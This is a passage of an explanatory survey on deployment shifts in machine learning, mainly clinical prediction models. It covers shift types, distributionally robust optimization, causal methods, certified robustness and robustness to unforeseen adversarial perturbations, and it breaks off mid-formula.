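# Declared and Unforeseen Deployment Shifts: What Robustness Guarantees Cover

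## What a deployment shift is and what it means to declare one

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. To build a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developers collect the records of past hospital patients, called the training data, and mark which patients developed sepsis. They run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. A hospital then runs the finished model on patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

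A deployment shift is a difference between the data or conditions on which developers trained a system and those it encounters in use. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than those in the training data, its scanner may come from another manufacturer, or it may record diagnoses under a new code. Such changes are also called dataset shift, domain shift and distribution shift, terms that differ only slightly in meaning, as Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. Developers can name some of these changes in advance and prepare the system for them, but others are unforeseen. To judge how far that preparation helps with unforeseen changes, we first need to know what naming a change involves.

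### What a test score measures

A model can memorize its training data, so developers test it on records they set aside before training, usually at random. The random split ensures that the training data and this held-out test data come from the same source, such as one hospital over the same years, with the same machines and the same habits among its doctors. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the assumption that training and test cases are independent draws from one distribution, meaning a fixed frequency for every possible case. The model's error on the test data is a good estimate of its error on further patients from that source. Setting aside more patients makes the estimate more precise, but it still applies only to the conditions under which the data were collected.

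A model's performance can drop modestly or sharply when conditions change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than its performance in the earlier period would predict. Across 13 clinical datasets, *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* found that the usual training and testing overestimated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one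 without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

Testing at a second hospital is therefore better than testing only at the first. But if the developers cannot say how the two hospitals differ, they can infer little about a third from a good result at the second, as Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

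Write X for the inputs to a model (age, temperature, laboratory values) and Y for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution P(X, Y) records how often each combination occurs, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The vertical bar means "given". The standard types of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose developers train a model on mostly young patients and the hospital using it then serves an older population. A 75-year-old with a given set of readings has the same risk as before, but there are now many more such patients. If the training data included only a few, the model's estimates for them were already rough, and those rough estimates now affect a large share of the hospital's patients.

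Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia might become more common one winter while the cases look the same as before. The shift changes how often an alarm is correct. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. When 10% of patients are sick, half of all alarms are correct. When 30% are sick, about 79% are correct, and any risk estimate that developers tuned to the old frequency is now too low.

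In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) gives the example of statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that made models of cardiovascular risk less accurate. A model that learned from untreated patients how strongly a cholesterol reading predicts a heart attack will overstate the risk once most patients with that reading take a statin, because the same reading then indicates a lower risk.

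Shifts of only one type are uncommon. Butler and colleagues consider simultaneous changes the norm in healthcare, and *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes how one event can cause several. For example, vaccination against COVID-19 made the disease rarer, which changed P(Y). It also changed how likely an infected person was to die, which is a concept shift for a model that predicts mortality.

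The three types are still useful because each includes an assumption about what does not change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) notes that without further assumptions, data from the old conditions generally support no conclusions about the new ones. A wrong assumption can do harm. A light adjustment of a model's outputs often repairs label shift, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, warn that it relies on no other shift being present. A new scanner can alter the model's outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease, so a hospital that applies the label-shift correction to a scanner problem may make the model worse.

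### The parts of a declaration

Developers declare a shift when they state what may change, by how much, and what they assume will stay fixed, and then build the system to withstand changes within those limits or test whether it does. A declaration needs all three parts. No test could show that "The model is robust to changes in the patient population" is false, because it includes no limit on how much the population may change.

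Subbaswamy and colleagues turned the three parts into inputs for an evaluation method. The user lists the variables whose distribution may change and those whose distribution must not, then chooses what proportion of the original patients may make up the altered population. A smaller proportion allows a larger change. Their example is a diagnostic model that uses laboratory test results. Hospitals differ in how readily doctors order the test, so the developers let ordering vary and hold the patients themselves constant. The choice of what to hold fixed affected the results for a real model. When all of the model's inputs could vary together, the most damaging population the method found had a very different age profile, so a developer worried about ordering habits would have learned about the wrong problem. When only test ordering could vary, the ages stayed as they were.

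Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, add that "what" and "how much" leave out "how". They take a similar testing example and write the probability that a doctor orders the test, given age A and disease Y, as

P(order | A, Y) = sigmoid(η(A, Y) + δ)

Here η gives the old ordering habits on the log-odds scale, sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability, and δ is the change. A single δ for everyone describes a hospital that orders more tests, or fewer, across the board. With separate values for sick and healthy patients, it describes a hospital that has changed whom it tests. Limits go on δ. With δ between −1.5 and 1.5, a patient who used to have an even chance of a test now has a chance somewhere between about 18% and 82%. (A population share is harder to read this way. In one simple case that they constructed, a seemingly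 reasonable 20% share corresponded to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.)

The declared limit can affect which model a developer builds. Thams and colleagues compared a model that used age, test orders and results with one that used only age and was therefore unaffected by changes in ordering. The fuller model did better over a wide range of ordering rates, and even its worst result within the ±1.5 limit beat the age-only model. It did worse only when testing fell a long way. A developer who declares a bounded change would therefore keep the laboratory data, while one who wants protection against any ordering policy might drop them. The conditions that a declaration permits form the robustness set, which is what a formal guarantee covers.

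Warning users about a change is different from declaring a shift. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed a one-page "Model Facts" label. Their sample label for a sepsis model warns clinicians not to use it outside settings where developers had evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns against assigning treatment automatically. These limits are sensible, but a warning about intensive care does not prepare the model for it, so moving the model there is still an undeclared shift in the terms used here.

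### Three ways to fall outside a declaration

Most simply, a shift can fall outside a declaration when a named change is larger than stated. Duan and colleagues describe an American online retailer that predicted which new customers would stop buying within a year. Its training data covered customers who joined between January and September 2012, when no promotion took more than 20% off. In October 2012 the company began offering "buy one, get two free", equivalent to two thirds off. For customers who joined a year or more after that, the AUC of one model fell from 0.729 to 0.676. Duan and colleagues mention no declaration, but one based on the company's records would have covered discounts only up to 20%, and the new discount was more than three times as large. It also brought a concept shift. Large discounts by email had been a sign that customers were about to leave, but after the promotion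 they were a sign that customers would stay.

A known feature can also change in a way that the declaration does not list. For example, the developers may have allowed for a uniform rise in laboratory testing, but the hospital instead starts testing its healthier patients more and its sicker ones less. A monitor that tracked only the overall testing rate might show nothing unusual. Hospitals can also change when they record information, which *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats as a separate type of shift. The patients and their illnesses stay the same, but staff take measurements at different times or skip some, so the recorded values no longer predict what they did. Naming a feature in a declaration therefore doesn't specify which changes to it are covered. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019)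 distinguishes a shift in a variable's average, a change in how strongly one cause acts on it, and an arbitrary change in the process that produces it. Protection against the first does not guarantee protection against the other two.

The last way is a change in something the developers never represented. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), on predicting the recurrence of cancer, points to genetic alterations that the dataset does not record. If they are more common at a second hospital, patients with identical records will relapse at a different rate there. Rotalinti and colleagues observe that early diagnostic models for COVID-19 had no variable for vaccination because there was no vaccine. Analyzing the existing data cannot fill this gap. Subbaswamy and colleagues concede that their method can change how often recorded events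 occur but cannot evaluate situations absent from the data. For example, emergency department records will not show how a model performs in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

### Undeclared and unforeseen

An undeclared shift is any deployment shift outside the declared list, whether the developers overlooked it, considered and dismissed it, or never imagined it. An unforeseen shift is an undeclared shift that nobody had described as a risk to this kind of system before it happened.

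The difference matters because the remedies differ. Longer and better lists can catch changes that other people have already described, but not changes nobody has thought of. The retailer's case belongs to the first group, at least as regards the event itself. Its developers did not plan for the promotion, although it was no secret and had launched eleven months before the retailer built its model in September 2013. The training data included no customers who joined after the launch, because it took a year to see whether a customer would come back.

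After a failure, almost any cause looks as if someone should have seen it coming. A hindsight test guards against this by relying only on documents dated before the event, and it has three possible verdicts:

- **Named:** the developers had listed the change, with limits that cover what happened. The shift was declared, and a failure means that the protection itself did not work.
- **Described but omitted:** someone had publicly described the change as a risk to this kind of system, and the developers' list did not cover it. A warning on the developers' own label counts as a description. The shift was undeclared but not unforeseen.
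- **Described nowhere:** no earlier description turns up. The shift was unforeseen, provisionally, since a single older document can overturn the verdict.

A shift should count as foreseen only if someone described it specifically enough. If "conditions may change" were enough, no shift would be unforeseen. A workable standard is that a developer who read the description could have used it to write a list entry naming what changes and which predictions get worse. The size of the change needs a separate check, because people often foresee an event but misjudge its scale.

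This test is harder to apply to a pandemic than to most events. Public health planners had expected one for decades, but few developers had listed one among the shifts a particular model might face. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts of a widely used sepsis model. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, it did so because nurses reported too many alarms. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

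Two articles from 2019 come close to describing such a shift beforehand. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* warned that patient populations and clinical practice keep changing after a model is built, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warned that a system may go on making confident errors in an "unanticipated patient context". Neither warning is specific enough for a developer to list as a declared shift. The swine flu epidemic of 2009 was a more specific precedent. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated influenza activity from web searches, failed to capture it. Finlayson and colleagues list that failure under new diseases and "black swan" events, but their checklist appeared in 2021. Sendak and colleagues published a sample label with a careful list of limits in March 2020, but none of the warnings they describe concerns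 a new infectious disease.

The kind of event and the size of the change probably deserve different verdicts. "Described but omitted" fits the kind of event, because it was already on record that a new epidemic could defeat a health-prediction system. This reading treats a flu tracker and a bedside alarm as systems of the same kind. A stricter reader, who wants an earlier document about sepsis alarms and fever, would answer "described nowhere" until one turns up. The size of the change is easier to judge. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of models that predicted deaths at a German university hospital, concludes that nobody could have foreseen at the start of the pandemic how far the data would move, and that developers could have adapted the models only in retrospect. A developer who had thought of a pandemic in 2019 could have put it on the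 list, but would have had little basis for setting the limit beside it.

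## How a guarantee against declared shifts works

Write f for a model and ℓ(f(X), Y) for its loss on one case, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The robustness set 𝒫 contains every joint distribution P of inputs and outcome that a declaration permits. The worst-case risk is

R(f) = sup { E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)] : P ∈ 𝒫 }

R(f) is the model's highest average loss across the permitted conditions. (The supremum, sup, is the maximum, or the value the averages approach if none reaches it.) So if the conditions at a hospital belong to 𝒫, the model's average loss there cannot exceed R(f).

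The proof is short, but it assumes that the set contains the true conditions, which is hard to ensure. Developers usually estimate part of the set from data, so they can only be fairly sure that the assumption holds. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) carries this uncertainty through to the guarantee. If the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%, the average loss stays below the worst-case value with at least the same probability.

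Developers can calculate R(f) for a finished model to find out how badly it might do. They can also train a model to make R(f) as small as possible, which is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Either way, R(f) limits an average over all patients, and some groups may fare worse than that average.

### A two-group example

Suppose a model errs on 5% of the patients in group A and 15% of those in group B. If B makes up a share p of all patients, the overall error is

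0.05(1 − p) + 0.15p = 0.05 + 0.10p

The overall error is 7% when group B's share is 20%. The developers declare that B's share may rise to 60% and assume that the error within each group will stay the same. Their robustness set contains every mixture with up to 60% from group B. Within this set, the overall error is highest at a 60% share, where it is 11%, so the developers promise that it will not exceed 11%.

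The hospital then buys a new scanner that doubles the error in group B to 30%. The overall error becomes 0.05 + 0.25p. It exceeds the promised limit once B's share passes 24%, well short of the 60% that the developers allowed for. At a 60% share, the error is 20%, almost twice the limit. At a 20% share, it is 10%, which is within the limit, so staff who checked only the overall error would not notice that the assumption had failed. To catch the problem, they would have to monitor the error within each group.

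*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies shifts of this kind, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. The paper uses group DRO, a training method from 2020 that allows any proportions. An average can't exceed its largest component, so the worst-case risk is the error of the worst group (15% in the example above). Training lowers the error of whichever group currently does worst.

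Ordinary training can leave a model much less accurate on that group than on the others. In a simulation with four groups, two of them made up 90% of the training data. TabPFN, a pretrained model for data in tables, was right about 66% of the time on average across the groups but only about 31% of the time in the worst one. Kim and colleagues retrained a tiny part of TabPFN with the group DRO objective. Across five benchmark datasets, its accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.9% to 72.6% on average, and its mean accuracy across groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. That mean gives every group equal weight, so the model may still have lost accuracy on the original mixture, where the large groups dominate.

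On an income-prediction task, the method raised worst-group accuracy in Arizona and Michigan but lowered it in Massachusetts, from 77.0% to 70.9%. Kim and colleagues had the method use groups that an algorithm formed by clustering similar records, instead of the true groups. Protecting those clusters does not necessarily protect the groups that people care about.

### A ball around the training data

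Developers who cannot list the groups can limit the overall size of the change instead. The standard DRO set is a ball around the training distribution P:

𝒫 = { Q : D(Q, P) ≤ r }

Here D is a measure of distance between distributions and r is the radius. Some measures, called divergences, compare how often the same cases occur. A divergence ball includes distributions where existing kinds of patient are more or less common, but none with new kinds. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the cases must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, so a Wasserstein ball can also include distributions with altered records. If every patient's temperature reading rises by half a degree, the distance is half a degree.

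The training algorithm repeatedly searches the ball for the distribution on which the current model does worst, then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on that distribution. The resulting model has a low worst-case risk over the ball. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the new distribution is within the radius.

The price depends on the radius. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive limits on a model's excess loss, meaning its loss in the new conditions beyond that of the best possible model there. Leaving out a remainder that does not depend on the radius, they find

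ordinary training: excess loss ≤ L · (distance from the training data to the new conditions)

DRO: excess loss ≤ L · (distance from the ball to the new conditions) + C(r)

L is a limit on how fast the loss can change as the data change. When the new conditions lie inside the ball, the distance in the DRO formula is zero. But the penalty C(r) applies whether or not a shift occurs, and it grows with the radius. Enlarging the ball makes it more likely to include the new conditions, but also makes the model more conservative everywhere. Both formulas are upper limits, so they show this trade-off without proving that DRO will do better at any particular hospital.

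*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) found the same trade-off in experiments with 5,000 altered test sets per problem. Declaring a very small set of shifts gave little protection, while declaring an overly large one made the model too cautious and less accurate. Duan and colleagues, whose retailer appeared in the previous section, compare the performance given up for protection to an insurance premium.

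Li and colleagues point out that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift. They also note that most earlier theory on DRO let the radius shrink toward zero as the training data grew. A ball like that allows for the chance errors of a limited sample but does not cover a real difference between hospitals, so a buyer can learn little from the term "distributionally robust" alone about how a model will cope with one. If developers know roughly how large a shift will be but not its direction, they can use the size as the radius. If they know the direction but badly underestimate the size, Li and colleagues find that a different method, robust satisficing, can do better. It sets a tolerable level of loss instead of a radius, then limits how fast the loss can grow beyond that level as conditions move away from the training data.

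Developers can also infer the limits from differences among the places where they have data. Duan and colleagues did this with records of about 8,000 intensive-care patients from four regions of the United States. They trained models on three regions to predict deaths in hospital and tested them on the fourth. Their version of DRO, which set separate limits for covariate shift and concept shift, had an average AUC of 0.914, against 0.852 for ordinary training and 0.868 for group DRO. The improvement is substantial, but it is an experimental result rather than a proof. Because the test patients all came from an unfamiliar region, the scores also do not show how much performance the method would have sacrificed in the familiar ones. Duan and colleagues caution that if a shift exceeds the range inferred from the training regions, the model may deteriorate much as an ordinary one would.

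Robust training can also take a lot of computation. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) describes one DRO method for label shift as impractical on its very large datasets.

A more basic problem is that a radius measures how large a shift is, but not how it could come about. A ball wide enough to contain a plausible change in laboratory testing may also contain populations that no hospital could have. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) explain this problem in general terms in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*. Guarding against these impossible populations makes the model less accurate. The remaining methods use knowledge about what can change to make the set smaller.

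### Explicit parameters for named changes

The evaluation method of Subbaswamy and colleagues keeps a limit on size but applies it to one part of the distribution. Call the variables that the user holds fixed Z (such as age and disease), those that may change W (whether a doctor orders a test) and everything else V. The distribution then splits into

P(Z) · P(W | Z) · P(V | W, Z)

and only the middle factor moves. The calculation starts with a machine-learning estimate of the model's expected error for each combination of W and Z. Then, among patients with the same Z, it picks out a chosen proportion with the highest expected error. The average error of the selected patients is the worst-case risk. Because the method takes the same proportion from every kind of patient, age and disease remain as common as before. A final correction removes bias from the machine-learning estimates. Subbaswamy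 and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the answer converges on the true worst-case risk as the data grow, with valid confidence intervals.

The researchers tested the method on a sepsis model built from emergency department records at one hospital, which ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them. The worst-case population reached that rate when the selected proportion was 39%, and the method's estimate of accuracy for that population roughly matched the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is a result from only one pair of hospitals. The researchers also used the second hospital's known ordering rate to choose the proportion, and a developer who didn't know that rate would have had to guess it. The estimates also become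 less certain as the proportion shrinks, so a small dataset may not support a declaration about a large shift.

Thams and colleagues replace the proportion with the parameter δ from the previous section, the change in the log-odds of a test order. The worst-case risk becomes

sup { E_δ[ℓ(f(X), Y)] : δ ∈ Δ }

where Δ holds the permitted values of δ. No data from the new hospital are necessary, because each altered population is a reweighted version of the training data. In their simulated example, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test about 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The model diagnoses patients from whether a doctor ordered the test and, if so, from the result. Suppose δ = 1 for everyone. A healthy patient's chance of a test rises from 27% to 50%, so each healthy patient who had a test now counts 0.50/0.27 ≈ 1.86 times, and each who did not counts 0.50/0.73 ≈ 0.68 times.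 The weights for sick patients follow in the same way. The weighted average of the model's losses estimates its loss at a hospital with the new habits.

For large changes, however, a few records can receive enormous weights and make the estimate unreliable. Searching for the worst δ is also hard when there are many parameters. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the training conditions with a quadratic:

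E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The slope g and the curvature H both come from the training data. For a uniform change in testing, g measures whether the model does worse on patients who had the test than on comparable patients who did not. If it does, more testing will at first increase the loss. The approximation is generally more accurate for small shifts, and Thams and colleagues prove a limit on its error. In the simulation, a slight increase in testing improved the model's performance a little, while a large increase harmed it. A decrease was more harmful than an increase. For δ between −2 and 2, the approximation identified the correct worst case.

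The calculation assumes that everything except the ordering of tests stays fixed, including the results that sick and healthy patients tend to get. If the laboratory bought a machine that gave higher readings, the worst-case figure would no longer apply, even if the ordering of tests barely changed.

Evaluating a model this way does not change it, so ordinary accuracy does not suffer. But choosing the parameters and their limits takes expert knowledge, and a poor choice can mislead. In a test with computer-generated faces, Thams and colleagues allowed 31 features of the population to shift, such as how often older women are bald. With an overall limit of 2 on the size of the shift, a classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average in the worst population they found. With a limit of 8, it fell by about 23 percentage points. The same classifier could therefore appear robust or fragile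 depending on the declared limit. Thams and colleagues also warn of "false confidence" if the specified shifts leave out important real-world changes.

### Causal diagrams that mark what may change

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the testing example, arrows run from age and disease to the decision to order a test, and from disease and that decision to the result. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that produces it from its causes. Developers mark the mechanisms that may change and assume the others will not. The diagram helps them avoid impossible scenarios, such as new ordering habits that make a hospital's patients older.

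Some causal methods aim for a model that predicts equally well however much the marked mechanism changes. These methods need no limit on the size of the shift, but they often discard useful information, like the laboratory data that the age-only model in the previous section ignored. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their ordinary sepsis model with one trained using a 2019 causal method to withstand changes in test ordering. The causal model's advantage grew as the permitted shift grew, but it was statistically significant only when the worst-case population was a tenth of the original or less.

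A diagram can also show that a model needs more information. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) simulated a change in how common a background variable V was. As the shift grew, a diagnostic model without access to V performed increasingly worse than the best possible model, and under a strong shift it did worse than random guessing. With V as an input, the model performed about as well as the best possible one throughout. Adding V worked because the relation between the diagnosis and all the inputs, including V, stayed the same.

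Other methods allow a limited change. Anchor regression, from 2021, uses a variable A that influences the rest of the data but is not influenced by them, perhaps a hospital's location. It divides the model's prediction errors into a part that A explains and a part that it does not, then minimizes

E[(unexplained part)²] + γ · E[(explained part)²]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model. A larger γ penalizes errors that vary with A. According to the theorem behind the method, as set out by Yang and colleagues, this expression equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts move the data in the directions in which A already moves it, and their average squared size is at most γ times that of the shifts A produced. Setting γ = 4 therefore covers shifts about twice as large as those in the training data. A newer method, Distributional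 Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG, 2026), uses several sets of training conditions. It minimizes the loss under normal conditions plus γ times the average extra loss under the others.

Both theorems assume that the variables depend on one another linearly and that the strength of each dependence stays fixed. They cover only shifts in directions that appear in the training data. In experiments on genetic data, *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) found that anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test data shifted in those directions, but did worse than ordinary least squares when some of the directions were new.

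Yang and colleagues propose a training method for developers who have data from only one set of conditions. They assume that the outcome equals some function of its causes plus random noise that is unrelated to the function's value. A model that has found this function makes errors of the same typical size whether its prediction is high or low, since only the noise remains. The method therefore compares the squared error among cases with predictions below a cutoff to the overall squared error, repeats the comparison at every cutoff, and penalizes the differences.

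They prove that this protects against changes in how often each predicted value occurs, as long as P(Y | X) stays the same. Finding the causal function requires a further assumption. In experiments on cells with altered genes, combining the new penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings. But data from a single source cannot confirm that the assumed causal structure is right, so this guarantee also depends on knowledge from outside the data.

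### Certified bounds on a single input

Certified robustness applies to one input at a time. A certificate proves that a model's prediction for that input will stay the same if the input changes by no more than a stated amount ε. For images, ε usually limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Developers can obtain a certificate by limiting how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its score f(x) is positive and "no" when it is negative, and its score never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Then no change smaller than |f(x)|/K can reverse the answer. With a score of 0.5 and K = 1, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than 0.5. In a neural network, developers can calculate a valid K by multiplying the limits for the individual layers, but the product may be far too high, which makes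 the certified distance tiny. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this with layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, and they scaled the design up to two billion parameters.

Randomized smoothing, which dates from 2019, works with existing classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the certified distance as

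r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on how often the most common answer appears, p₂ is an upper limit for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is about 0.64. Because p₁ and p₂ are estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with high probability. Each prediction also requires many runs of the model.

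A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the proportion of test cases that a model both gets right and can certify. If every test input changes by at most ε and keeps its correct label, the model's error rate cannot exceed 1 minus its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one LipNeXt model has an ordinary accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at ε = 36/255. Its error rate is therefore 15.0% on the original images and at most 26.8% when they change by up to ε.

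The changes the certificate covers are very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If a new camera made every value one step brighter, the total change would be about 55/255, which is more than the certified distance. The certificate also assumes that the mixture of cases stays the same, so it would not cover the rise in group B's share in the two-group example.

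Accuracy is lower when the guarantee covers larger distances. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the best LipNeXt model for ε = 36/255 has an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. Hu and colleagues trained another model of the same size for ε = 1, a distance about seven times as large, and it has an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

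## Whether protection carries over to undeclared shifts

A worst-case guarantee does not apply outside its robustness set. A model trained to satisfy such a guarantee may still perform better than an ordinary model under undeclared shifts, perhaps because they resemble the declared ones. Researchers test this by training a model against some shifts and evaluating it on others.

In the terms used here, the held-out shifts are only undeclared, because someone had to describe each one to build the test, though many papers call them "unforeseen". No experiment can include a change that nobody has thought of, and good results on held-out shifts may overstate how well protection carries over to such changes.

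### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose that a tenth of the patients at a new hospital have a combination of readings that never occurred in the training data. The same training data could have come from a world where all of these patients have the disease or from one where none do. Training would produce the same model in both worlds, with the same answers. If it labels 70% of the unfamiliar patients as sick, it is wrong about 30% of them in the first world and 70% in the second. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or higher, and no training method can guarantee better than a coin toss for these patients. More data from the original hospital would not help, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

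Concept shift can do even more damage. If nothing limits how P(Y | X) changes, every correct answer to a yes-or-no question could flip, and a model that was right 95% of the time would then be right 5% of the time.

Whether protection carries over to an undeclared shift therefore depends on an assumption that links the shift to something in the training data. Theorists have tried to state such links precisely enough to prove results from them.

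### Foreseen and unforeseen adversaries

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, study adversaries, meaning attackers who alter a model's inputs to cause errors. Let N(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x that an adversary can choose from, including x itself. The adversarial risk is

L_N(f) = E[ max { ℓ(f(x′), y) : x′ ∈ N(x) } ]

The adversary picks the most damaging version of each input, and the risk averages the resulting losses.

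Developers train a model f against a set of options S, while the adversary's actual options form a set T. The adversary is foreseen if T lies inside S. The worst option in T then can't be worse than the worst option in S, so L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f), and the protection holds. The adversary is unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. L_T(f) is then at least as high as L_S(f), but the definitions do not limit how much higher. For example, if developers train an image classifier against changes of up to 8 steps in each color value, an attacker who can make changes of up to 4 steps is foreseen. One who can make changes of up to 8 steps and also warp the image is unforeseen.

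Developers can measure only L̂_S(f), the adversarial risk on their own sample under the attacks they know. Dai and colleagues split the difference between this figure and the risk they care about into two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

The last bracket is the error from a limited sample, which earlier theory already covered. The bracket before it comes from the mismatch between the attacks, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

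To limit the mismatch, Dai and colleagues treat the model as a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of internal numbers, followed by a classifier that turns those numbers into an answer. They define the variation of h as the average, over inputs, of the greatest distance between the features of any two versions available to the adversary:

V(h, T) = E[ max { ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ : x₁, x₂ ∈ T(x) } ]

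Their bound is

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The bound holds because the most damaging version in S and the most damaging version in T both belong to T, so their features differ on average by no more than V(h, T). The classifier can magnify that difference by at most a factor of σ, and the loss by at most a further factor of ρ.

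Developers can calculate V(h, S) but not V(h, T), which depends on attacks they don't know. They therefore need a rule that bounds the variation under unknown attacks and keeps that bound small when the variation under known attacks is small. Dai and colleagues call such a rule an expansion function. It must hold for every feature extractor that the training method might produce, and it must give zero when the known variation is zero.

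Sometimes no expansion function exists. If the developers trained against no alterations, V(h, S) is zero for every model, while V(h, T) can be large. The same problem arises if they varied only the brightness of images, because a feature extractor that ignores brightness but reacts strongly to rotation has zero variation under the known attack and high variation under the unknown one. An expansion function exists for linear feature extractors that respond to all directions with comparable strength, when both the known and the unknown attacks limit the overall size of the pixel changes. Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether this result extends to neural networks. They measured variation in 315 saved versions of a network for each of two kinds of training attack and found a roughly linear relation, but only between attacks that limit pixel changes. They also warn that the bound can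 be loose.

In their experiments, the result depended heavily on the type of attack. They trained a network to resist small pixel changes on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the previous section. It classified 88.5% of ordinary images correctly, and 66.7% of images under the attack it had trained against. Accuracy was still 66.5% when the attacker could also recolor the image, but fell to 0.8% when the attacker could instead combine the pixel changes with slight warping.

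Dai and colleagues then added a penalty on variation during training, calculated using only the known attack. Accuracy on warped images rose to 34.4%. Against an attacker who could choose among all the tested methods, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 11.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three points. In a larger network, the penalty raised accuracy against the combined attacks from 1.1% to 14.7% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 13 points. Encouraging stable features therefore also helped against attacks outside the training set, but even the improved networks failed on most images when the attacker could choose the method.

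### Directions that never varied in training

Most deployment shifts have no attacker behind them. For these, *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* describes what training data from several places can and cannot reveal. Its authors, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, assume that the outcome depends linearly on the inputs:

Y = β · X + noise

The coefficients β are the same in all conditions, which differ only by a shift added to X. Hidden causes may affect both the inputs and the noise.

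Suppose the training hospitals differ in their patients' average age but not in average blood pressure. Comparing hospitals then shows how the outcome responds when age shifts. For blood pressure, the developers have only its correlation with the outcome among patients, part of which may come from a hidden cause such as frailty. Different values of the blood pressure coefficient fit the training data equally well, and each implies a different worst-case risk at a hospital where blood pressure shifts. Kostin and colleagues call this risk partially identified, meaning that the data only narrow it down to a set of possible values.

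They propose to judge a model by the highest worst-case risk among all the explanations that fit the training data. In a simple case with one unseen direction, a shift in that direction contributes

γ′ · (C + |b|)²

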